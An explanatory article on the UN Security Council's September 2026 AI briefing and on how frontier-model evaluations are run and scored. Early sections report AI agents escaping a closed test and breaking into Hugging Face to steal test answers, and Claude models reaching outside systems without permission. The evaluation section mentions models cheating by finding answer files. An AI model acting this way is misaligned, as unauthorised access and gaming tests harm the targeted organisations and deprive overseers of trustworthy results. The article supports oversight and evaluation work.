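# What Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked of the UN Security Council in September 2026: common AI model tests, incident reports and oversight

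## What happened at the Security Council on 23 September 2026?

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, briefed the United Nations Security Council in New York on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and the two compete to build the most capable AI systems. Both men said the world's countries have to set safeguards for the technology their own companies are developing, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

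The United Nations describes the Security Council as the main body responsible under its Charter, or founding treaty, for maintaining international peace and security. The Council has 15 members, of which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has noted that this arrangement still reflects the world of 1945. The General Assembly, where all UN members have a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The presidency rotates monthly, and the country that holds it usually chooses one or two themes of its own for the Council to discuss.

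The Security Council meeting of 23 September was a briefing, in which invited speakers tell the members what they know, the members respond with statements, and nobody votes. Nothing that Altman or Amodei asked for therefore became an obligation that day for any government or company. To make a decision, the Council votes on a resolution, which needs nine votes in favour and can be vetoed by any of the five permanent members. These include the United States and China, the two countries that dominate AI development, so either could veto a resolution on the same subject.

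### Why France called the meeting

France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026. A month later its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained his reasons in an essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), which began with the events of that summer. In July, AI agents from OpenAI, systems that carry out many steps on their own, escaped a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test answers. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered outside systems without permission.

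Barrot concluded that AI models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that the risk was serious enough for the Council to take up. He added that it would be naive to think governments had heard about every such case.

The Security Council mostly deals with wars, sanctions and peacekeeping. France argued that AI was also a matter for the Council because it puts dual-use expertise within easier reach, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Dual-use expertise is knowledge that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and France had the cyber, biological and chemical fields in mind. If AI makes it easier to attack a power grid or produce a pathogen, it affects international security, and the Council has a reason to discuss it. The timing also helped, because ministers were already in New York for the General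 Assembly's yearly week of speeches by national leaders. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements there. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it.

### The terms the speakers used

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so one that qualified two years ago probably does not today. Only a few companies build frontier models, which is partly why the Council wanted to hear from these executives.

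An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers make one by connecting a model to software that acts on its output. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This loop can run thousands of times without anybody reading the output. With a plain chatbot, a person decides whether to act on each answer, but an agent's mistake may already have changed something on a real computer by the time anybody sees it.

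*Alignment* means making an AI system act in line with what people intend and value. It is difficult because developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it out line by line. They repeatedly adjust the model towards outputs that score well, but a high score is only a stand-in for what they want. In the July break-in, for example, copied answers would have scored as well as honest ones, but the people who set the exercise wanted the agents to solve it.

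Amodei named misuse and loss of control as two main dangers in his speech, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, and Amodei's example was developing biological weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Amodei thought this could happen if AI capabilities grew faster than developers' ability to control them.

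A remedy for misuse may do nothing to prevent loss of control, and vice versa. A model that does whatever its user wants poses no problem of control, but it is just what someone planning an attack would want. The usual defences against misuse, restricting who can use a model and training it to refuse certain requests, do little to stop an agent from taking a harmful step nobody asked for. To guard against that, developers have to find out how the system behaves when it has the chance to break its instructions, and monitor it while it works.

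Losses of control also vary greatly in scale. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, by Barrot's account. Altman was talking about something permanent when he told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The July events show that agents can get past the barriers around a test and do damage outside. They are much weaker evidence that people might one day be unable to stop such a system at all. That larger claim rests on a forecast of how capable the systems will become. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) mentions one way warnings around the meeting said this could happen, in which AI systems start to improve themselves.

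### The meeting itself

Barrot chaired the meeting, a ministerial-level briefing titled "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". The Council's programme listed it as the 10,228th meeting, according to Red Star News's *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026), a Chinese report from the same day. The agenda item was "Maintenance of international peace and security", a broad heading the Council had also used for its AI meetings in 2024 and 2025.

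Recent events prompted the meeting, but France held it ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, on a date that suited visiting ministers. *IA: potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (Boursorama, 2026) reported that a French diplomatic source had told journalists on 14 September, nine days ahead, that a Council meeting on AI should take place during the Assembly week. The label "emergency session" therefore does not fit, although some outlets used it, including Swartz (2026) in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards*.

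Four people briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. A French official had given their names in that order the day before, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Altman spoke in the chamber, while Amodei and Delangue appeared on a screen, Delangue over a poor connection. Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in, so the speakers included the heads of both the firm whose agents escaped and the firm they broke into.

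Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped to found modern AI. He co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, and was the only one of the four speakers who did not represent a company. He spoke before the executives and criticised their companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, quotes him as saying that the companies admit catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He told the ambassadors that the companies' own choices had created the race with competitors that they often use to explain their speed. In response to the suspicion that the warnings are a marketing stunt, he said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. That is a good reply as far as the incidents are concerned, but it does not settle what the companies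 stand to gain from the rules they ask for.

Governments also spoke, though not all of them sent ministers to the ministerial meeting. Britain sent its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, and the United States sent Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, while China and Russia sent diplomats from their UN missions. The governments disagreed about whether the world needs any new international rules for AI.

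Two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were also expected to take part. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would brief the Council. A day later, Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, also citing Reuters, named both companies as expected speakers. Neither seems to have made a statement. The French official's list had four names, none of them a Chinese company. The strongest evidence is from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which would hardly have left out a Chinese speaker. After the meeting, its reporters Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, named the same four invited speakers. It is unclear whether the two companies declined or sent someone only to listen.

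On 23 September the Council heard about common standards for frontier models from two American companies but no Chinese ones. This matters because any such standard would have to cover Chinese developers too.

### Earlier Council meetings on AI

This was at least the fourth time that AI had formally come before the Council, although Zhang described it as the second. The United Kingdom held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. South Korea held another in September 2025.

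James Cleverly, then British foreign secretary, chaired the July 2023 meeting, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The briefers were the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark told the Council that the most useful step was to develop ways to test AI systems for their capabilities, possible misuses and safety flaws, according to The Garden Island's *Exec tells UN council big tech can't be trusted with AI safety*. Anthropic had therefore made a similar case to the Council three years before Amodei asked for common tests in 2026.

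The American meeting of December 2024 was a ministerial-level briefing, like the French one, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair it. South Korea chose an open debate, in which countries outside the Council may also speak, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, presided. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the briefers for that debate as Guterres, Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Bengio, whose 2026 appearance was therefore his second on the subject. Members had also discussed AI less formally. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted a gathering on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, France co-hosted another on trustworthy AI in April 2025, and the Council held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026, three weeks before the briefing, as the Center on International Cooperation's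 *Aware but Unwired* (2026) notes.

The Council had met on AI before, but Security Council Report called the French meeting the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the Center on International Cooperation used nearly the same words. The earlier meetings dealt mainly with what people and states do with AI. The United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* page for the 2025 debate, for instance, mentions generative models, AI systems that support decisions and AI-enabled weapons, and lists the debate's broad aim as getting the most benefit from AI at the least risk. In September 2026 the members met to discuss what might happen as the systems themselves grow more capable, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

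The claim to be first is true only of the meeting's focus, since Clark had raised untested and unpredictable systems in the same chamber in 2023. At that time, though, no company had reported its own agents breaking into somebody else's computers. When the Council returned to AI on 24 November 2026, the theme had shifted to drones and AI in war, and Guterres spoke about "killer robots", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

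## What exactly did Altman and Amodei ask for?

Sam Altman asked the Security Council for common standards for testing frontier models and assessing their risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about threats. Dario Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for ways to check that countries keep their commitments. He also wanted common testing standards and an alert system for incidents that matter to global security. Altman did not propose any bans, and neither man asked for licences, a halt to development or a new international agency.

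### Altman's requests

*OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), by the technology news site IT之家, paraphrases Altman's speech in Chinese almost from beginning to end. It is better evidence of the subjects he covered than of his exact words.

Altman wanted a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier AI compatible. A standard here is an agreed rule for testing a model, scoring the result or classifying a risk. The standards would cover a model's capabilities, its risks, the adequacy of its safeguards, and human oversight of increasingly autonomous systems. Two laboratories that test the same model for the same danger can ask different questions and get scores that can't be compared. Altman argued that shared standards would let governments compare evidence and verify that others were complying.

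Each government would decide how to put the shared standards into law, and any obligation would come from that law. A test could be compulsory in France and optional in the United States, but officials in both countries would read the result the same way.

Altman also said that the standards must not entrench the leading companies or favour one business model. He said they should suit both newcomers and established laboratories, whether they develop open models, which anyone can download, or closed ones, which stay on the company's own computers.

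Altman asked for "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He also wanted agreed ways to classify incidents, IT之家 reported, so that the world could learn from failures before one became a disaster. This only works if companies also report small failures and near misses, which usually come first. Altman did not say who would receive the reports or how quickly companies would have to send them.

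The secure channels are separate from incident reports, which describe something an AI system has already done. Governments and technical experts would use the channels to warn operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, about new threats and newly found vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker can use. The channels have to be secure because a description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers as well as the engineers who have to fix it.

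Altman also asked AI companies not to train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Xinhua's slightly fuller account, companies need strong evidence that a system can be aligned, monitored and kept safe before they build it.

Training is an early point to demand such evidence. A rule that applies only once a company offers a model to customers would not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

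Altman did not say who would judge whether a company's case was strong enough. He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, this would end frontier development, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. To apply the idea, governments or companies would have to turn it into a risk threshold, a level of measured capability or risk at which a safeguard or decision is required.

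Later in the autumn, an OpenAI post by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, according to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The post did not specify where the threshold lies or how a company would pass the check.

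In September Altman also urged particular caution about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take part in developing AI, because automating that work could greatly speed up progress. OpenAI is itself pursuing recursive self-improvement and intends to continue. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published two days before the meeting, includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of its three main goals. That goal also includes finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

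### Amodei's requests

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* that Amodei called AI the most important global security issue. He thought its risks were serious enough for the Council to address, rather than only economic or technology ministries. He said that if progress continued at its recent pace, AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, maybe less. He uses this phrase for a very large number of AI systems that each work at the level of the best human experts.

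Xinhua listed three areas in which he wanted countries to cooperate. The first was narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Few governments would openly defend a right to do that, so rivals could sign such a ban more easily than a general agreement on AI. But the ban would cover only one form of misuse and would not address loss of control.

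Amodei's second area was evaluation and verification. States would need systems to assess what frontier models can do and to verify commitments without relying on trust. Otherwise, the ban on AI bioweapons would be only a promise. Amodei did not name a verification method.

His final requests, the closest to Altman's, were for common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and for a notification system for AI incidents significant to global security.

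Amodei also said that Anthropic already tests every model for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and that it publishes its risk reports. Stanciuc noted that the company had also reported four cases that summer in which Claude models reached real outside systems during tests. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure each technology it released was safe. But he added that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company", ABC News reported. This is a fair argument for common tests, since Anthropic's own tests don't cover its competitors' models.

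### The two lists compared

The table lists each measure as the published accounts of the two speeches describe it. The last column shows what a government would still have to decide before acting.

| Measure | Who asked | Who would act | How binding | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards for testing models and assessing risks | Both | Governments; Altman also wanted a mechanism to link national and international standards | Altman left this to each country's law; Amodei named no legal form | Who writes the standards; which result makes a safeguard obligatory |
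| Incident reports and a way to classify incidents | Altman | Presumably companies, reporting to authorities | No legal form named | What counts as an incident; the deadline; who receives the report |
| Notification of incidents significant to global security | Amodei | Presumably governments, warning each other | No legal form named | How serious an incident must be; who must hear of it |
| Secure channels for vulnerabilities and threats | Altman | Governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts | No legal form named | Who runs the channels; whether rival countries would share one |
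| Strong evidence of human control before training | Altman | AI companies | A principle for companies, with no penalty | Who judges the evidence |
| Narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI bioweapons | Amodei | All countries | A commitment between states, in no particular legal form | What counts as a breach; what follows from one |
| Systems for evaluating models and verifying commitments | Amodei | States | Depends on the commitment that states want to check | The method; how much access checkers get to companies' models |

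Altman and Amodei made different requests about incidents. Altman wanted the world to learn from failures, which calls for many reports, including minor ones. Amodei wanted an alert for the few incidents that matter to global security. The July break-in at Hugging Face clearly belongs in Altman's system. It is unclear whether it would have triggered Amodei's alert, because the agents stole test answers from a company rather than attacking a state, and he did not define which incidents would qualify.

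Amodei's version was closer to what governments were already discussing. Shortly before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had talked about a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Borenstein and Peltz reported.

The lists also differ because the two men started from partly different dangers. Both named loss of control, but Altman's other concern was the concentration of power in too few hands, while Amodei's was misuse. This fits with Amodei's decision to begin with biological weapons and with the conditions about newcomers and open models that Altman attached to his standards. The difference is only one of emphasis, though, since according to Borenstein and Peltz both men called on the world to keep the power of AI from ending up in one company or country.

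### What neither man asked for, and what Bengio did

Yoshua Bengio, who spoke first, asked for considerably more than Altman and Amodei did. His requests are easier to identify than theirs because he published his full text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*.

Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, which would mean that a company needs an authority's permission before it builds or releases a model. Before training a system, and again before releasing it, developers would have to convince independent experts that doing so is safe. They would also have to monitor and report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Bengio also wanted compulsory liability insurance. If insurers judged the risk well, a developer with weak safeguards would pay more for cover or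 fail to get any, giving it a financial reason to improve them. He also called for joint work on technical solutions that make AI safe by design, with international agreements to guarantee them.

Altman told the Council that he largely agreed with Bengio. Both think a developer should have good evidence of safety before it trains a model, but they differ over who has to be convinced. Bengio said it should be independent experts, and his licensing system would let an authority refuse permission. Altman said only that companies should not go ahead without a strong case, which leaves open whether each company could judge its own.

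Bengio did not say whether national governments or an international body would issue the licences he proposed. His standard of proof might also be impossible to meet for now. If he is right that the companies have no convincing technical solutions, no developer could demonstrate safety to independent experts, and a strict licensing rule would amount to a halt until somebody found a solution. Some people would regard a halt as the purpose of such a rule, but the prospect of one helps explain why companies that intend to keep building would prefer common tests to licences.

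Altman and Amodei discussed slowing AI development but did not ask for a pause. Amodei repeated his 12 September call to pace frontier AI development, and ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) described both men as having called for a slower pace. At the meeting, each promised that his company would slow down if necessary, and Altman said OpenAI had done so before. Neither named a test result or event that would oblige his company to stop, and ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models since first calling for a slowdown. The promise gained some substance when OpenAI later said it had chosen to temporarily stop training and testing its strongest models to improve safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

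Neither man proposed a general treaty on AI. Amodei's narrow agreements could be treaties or political declarations. Altman's mechanism for linking national and international standards could be anything from a permanent office to a regular meeting of existing testing bodies, so he did not clearly ask for a new agency.

Modest requests made political sense that week. On 22 September, the day before Altman and Amodei made theirs, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. Because the United States can veto any Council resolution, a plan for a world regulator would have needed its support. Common measurements are much harder to describe as foreign control, because each country may put them into its own law as it likes.

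### How the requests had changed since 2023

Anthropic's requests grew out of Jack Clark's call for ways to test AI systems, which he made in the same chamber in July 2023. By September 2026 companies were routinely running such tests, and Amodei wanted countries to use the same tests, check each other's commitments and warn each other when something went wrong.

In June 2026, Amodei had proposed tougher measures in an essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential". He called for mandatory third-party tests for several categories of risk, including biological weapons and cybersecurity threats. According to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*, he also argued that a government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if the tests showed it was too dangerous. The tests he proposed to the Council covered much the same dangers, but published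 accounts of his speech mention no power to block a model.

OpenAI's ideas changed more often, particularly about what sort of institution should do the work. *AI progress and recommendations*, one early version, proposed that frontier laboratories themselves agree on shared safety principles and perhaps on standards for testing whether people can control an AI system. It compared this to how societies developed building codes and fire standards. OpenAI also wanted public oversight in proportion to what the systems can do.

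At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). That agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, so the comparison suggested an organisation with its own staff and powers.

After attending the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June, Altman published a different plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. He now wanted "a US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would establish accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). It would also make the technology available to countries and companies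 that took part and followed the rules.

That last element gave the forum a means of enforcement that Altman's September requests lack. A country that broke the rules or didn't join could lose access to the technology, so it would have a reason to comply even without a treaty. The incentive would be strong for countries that depend on American models and weak for China, whose companies build their own capable models. The plan was also somewhat inconsistent, because Altman argued that no single country should dominate AI but wanted one country to lead the forum.

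OpenAI was still arguing for American leadership on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met. Its proposal that day called for a mechanism to support complementary national and international standards, and for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. The final section argued that the United States should lead. Ruberry (2026) and Constantin (2026) both mentioned the American role in their headlines, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* and *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*.

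In the Council chamber Altman presented the same mechanism, measurements and protocols. Accounts of his speech, including the detailed one by IT之家, mention neither American leadership nor access to technology as a reward for following the rules. According to Reuters, he said instead that countries that compete and do not always like each other have come together over powerful new technologies in the past. This message was better suited to a body on which China and Russia have permanent seats. OpenAI's written proposal was only two days old, so the speech does not show that the company had stopped wanting the United States in charge.

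Altman and Amodei both asked the Council for less than they or their companies had asked for elsewhere. Altman had first proposed an agency and then a forum. By September he was asking only for a loosely defined mechanism, and he had dropped the one incentive he had offered for obeying the rules. Amodei had earlier wanted a government to have the power to block a model, but he asked the Council for agreements that no government would find hard to accept.

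The change of audience explains much of this. A national government can pass a law and fine a company that breaks it, while the Council would need rival powers to agree. Two weeks before the meeting, OpenAI was still asking for binding rules at home. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do, and would continue to support state laws until Congress acted. The September requests make most sense as the international half of a plan in which countries agree on how to measure the danger and each government decides what companies must do about it. The plan's weakness is that a government can accept the measurements without requiring companies to do anything.

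## How would common tests of AI models work?

Altman and Amodei both asked for common standards for testing AI models. A model test, or evaluation, measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Governments, AI companies and outside firms already run many such tests and have begun to write shared rules for them. So far those rules cover question-and-answer tests much better than tests of AI agents, which matter more for the dangers the two men described.

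### A test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a useful example on 1 December 2026. It had tested whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. Two of them, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

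A tester begins by choosing a risk and defining what to measure. AISI, for example, asked whether a model could get into a company network on its own when experts had designed the network to be secure. A question like "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague. Writing the question down first also limits what the tester may conclude afterwards. This advice comes early in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, the international network of government testing bodies.

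The tester then builds tasks that simulate the risk. For cyberattacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent pursues a goal such as finding protected data. The range in this test, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy.

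Testers can simulate cyberattacks more easily than most other dangers. They can't have a model help make a real biological weapon to see whether it works, so they rely on substitutes. They may ask the model expert questions or run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task using the model with how well they do it using an ordinary tool, such as internet search. The less a substitute resembles the real danger, the less testers can learn about that danger from a score.

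Testers next choose which tools the model has, how long it may work, how much reasoning it may do, and whether its safeguards are on. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block its answers. A test with safeguards on shows what the public can get from the product, while a test with them off shows what the model itself can do, and so what an attacker could do with it after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model. NAAIMES asks testers to record which of these they measured and why.

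Testers also adjust their instructions to get the best performance out of a model, a practice called capability elicitation. If they tune the instructions on the same questions they use for the final score, the score measures how well they tuned the instructions to those questions. NAAIMES describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

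The tester then runs the test many times, because a model can respond differently to the same instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra got into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Scoring is simple on a cyber range, where the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't. Written answers are harder to mark. Testers often use another AI model as the judge, and they should then check a sample of its marks against human ones. They also have to read the records of the runs, since a model can score well by cheating. NAAIMES mentions models that look up the answers online or find solution files left in the test environment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also looking for test answers.

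In the last step, someone compares the score with a risk threshold. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted fuller access. OpenAI set both the threshold and the consequence of crossing it, and a government might have been stricter.

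### What the British result depended on

GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per successful run, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. Those figures are striking, but they belong to a particular set of conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an explainer on a small news site, lists most of them:

- AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
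- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would.
- The models had no internet access, which probably made the task harder.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer weak points but also less to search.
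- AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from before its release, between 10 and 13 November.

The setup error weakens the headline claim most, because the test mixed two different skills, getting into a network from outside and moving around once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. Because the test had no security team, the result can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed on a live network or done lasting harm there.

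The comparison between models is more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved the range, while its successors solved it every time in the autumn. AISI acknowledges that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. AISI also described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a longer or better-prepared attempt might get further.

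### What a model can do and how it tends to behave

Zero Energy is a capability test, which measures what a model can do when told to try. A propensity test measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way without being asked to. For instance, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra stays within the limits of its permitted task, including in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks.

Capability tests are more useful for assessing the risk of misuse, because an attacker supplies the bad intention and needs only the model's ability. For loss of control to happen, a model must be able to get past its restrictions and must do so without being told. Amodei asked the Council for common standards covering both dangers, so he was in effect asking for tests of both ability and behavior.

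A single success in a test proves that a model can do something, but a model that behaves well in every test run, however many there are, could still misbehave later.

Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and it never breaks a rule. If the model had a 1% chance of failing on each run, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so the tester can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. But a rate close to 1% remains possible, and would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

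The true failure rate might be far lower, or zero, but bringing the upper limit down to one failure in a million uses would take about three million runs without a failure. At $168 each, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those runs would cost roughly $500 million. Most tests of behaviour cost much less per run but would need just as many runs.

By the same arithmetic and at the same level of confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. This uncertainty hardly matters in a test for a dangerous ability, because an attacker who succeeds four times out of five is about as worrying as one who always succeeds. It does matter in a test of whether a model follows a safety rule, since a model that obeys only four times out of five would be useless.

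### Why one try is not enough

*Humanity's First Exam*, a test that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, shows how much a model's score can fall when the tester requires it to be right every time. The test has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions do not test for dangerous abilities.

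The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers asked every model each question six times and calculated two scores. The first, which is the usual one, is the chance that a single answer is right. The second is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all.

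On a single try, the five best of the 18 models were right 96 to 98% of the time. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%.

The stricter score drops sharply with even occasional errors. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its single-try score for that question is 83%. But only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers leave out the wrong one, so the chance that four answers picked at random are all right is one in three. The score for the whole family is then at most 33%.

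The leading models' scores dropped much less than they would have if mistakes were random, because errors cluster on particular questions. With random errors, a model that is right 97% of the time would have only about a 60% chance of being right 16 times in a row, but the actual figure was 86%. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and about half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Intermittent errors are harder for a safety tester to find, because a rare failure may not appear in hundreds of tries, while a consistent one appears on the first.

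The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Individual volunteers made mistakes too, answering 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly, and nobody tested whether they would get the same question right 16 times. Nearly three quarters of the models' wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, a task that many uses of AI don't involve.

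Still, the gap between models depends a good deal on the choice of score. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 percentage points on a single try and by 29 points when every answer has to be right. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help an attacker should check whether it ever succeeds in several tries. To test a rule that a model must not break, the tester needs the score that counts only perfect records.

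### Why results need a common standard

Testers have published very different results for GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. The model solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, reports that it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, and none of the "Elite" ones. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39% on a version rebuilt from software flaws of the previous three months, according to OpenAI's own figures, as recounted in noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*.

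These results come from different tasks, so they don't contradict one another. But a minister who saw only the first result would get a different impression from one who saw only the second, and neither would know how another country's model compared.

Even on a single test, the settings can matter as much as the model. When Kelly and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5.5 do more reasoning, its consistency score on their exam rose from 35% to 68%. If a government had set a threshold of 50%, the same model would have passed or failed depending on a setting that the government's rule might not have specified.

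The number of runs matters too. Earlier in 2026, AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range. The first version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This is weak evidence that the newer version was better, because if the two had been equally good, chance alone would have given the newer one a lead at least this large nearly one time in five. The newer version also solved a second range, which no earlier model had managed, and that was better evidence of progress.

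A common standard would therefore have to cover the tasks, how to score results and how many runs to make. Testers would also need to report the safeguards, tools and reasoning settings they used. NAAIMES says that scoring should always be the same, but that instructions may differ when the aim is to find out the most each model can do, because wording that suits one model may hold another back. This is sensible, but a company whose model looks dangerous could argue that the tester tried harder with it than with a rival's.

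Several written standards already exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a document on good practice in automated tests, as a draft for public comment. The NAAIMES guide of July 2026 builds on it. In Europe, companies can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter has an appendix on testing. As NAAIMES summarises it, a model test must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

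Internal validity means that the result reflects what the tester set out to measure rather than a fault in the test. External validity means that the result holds in the real world, and reproducibility means that another tester could get the same result. In the British test, the setup error is a problem of internal validity, and the missing security team is a problem of external validity.

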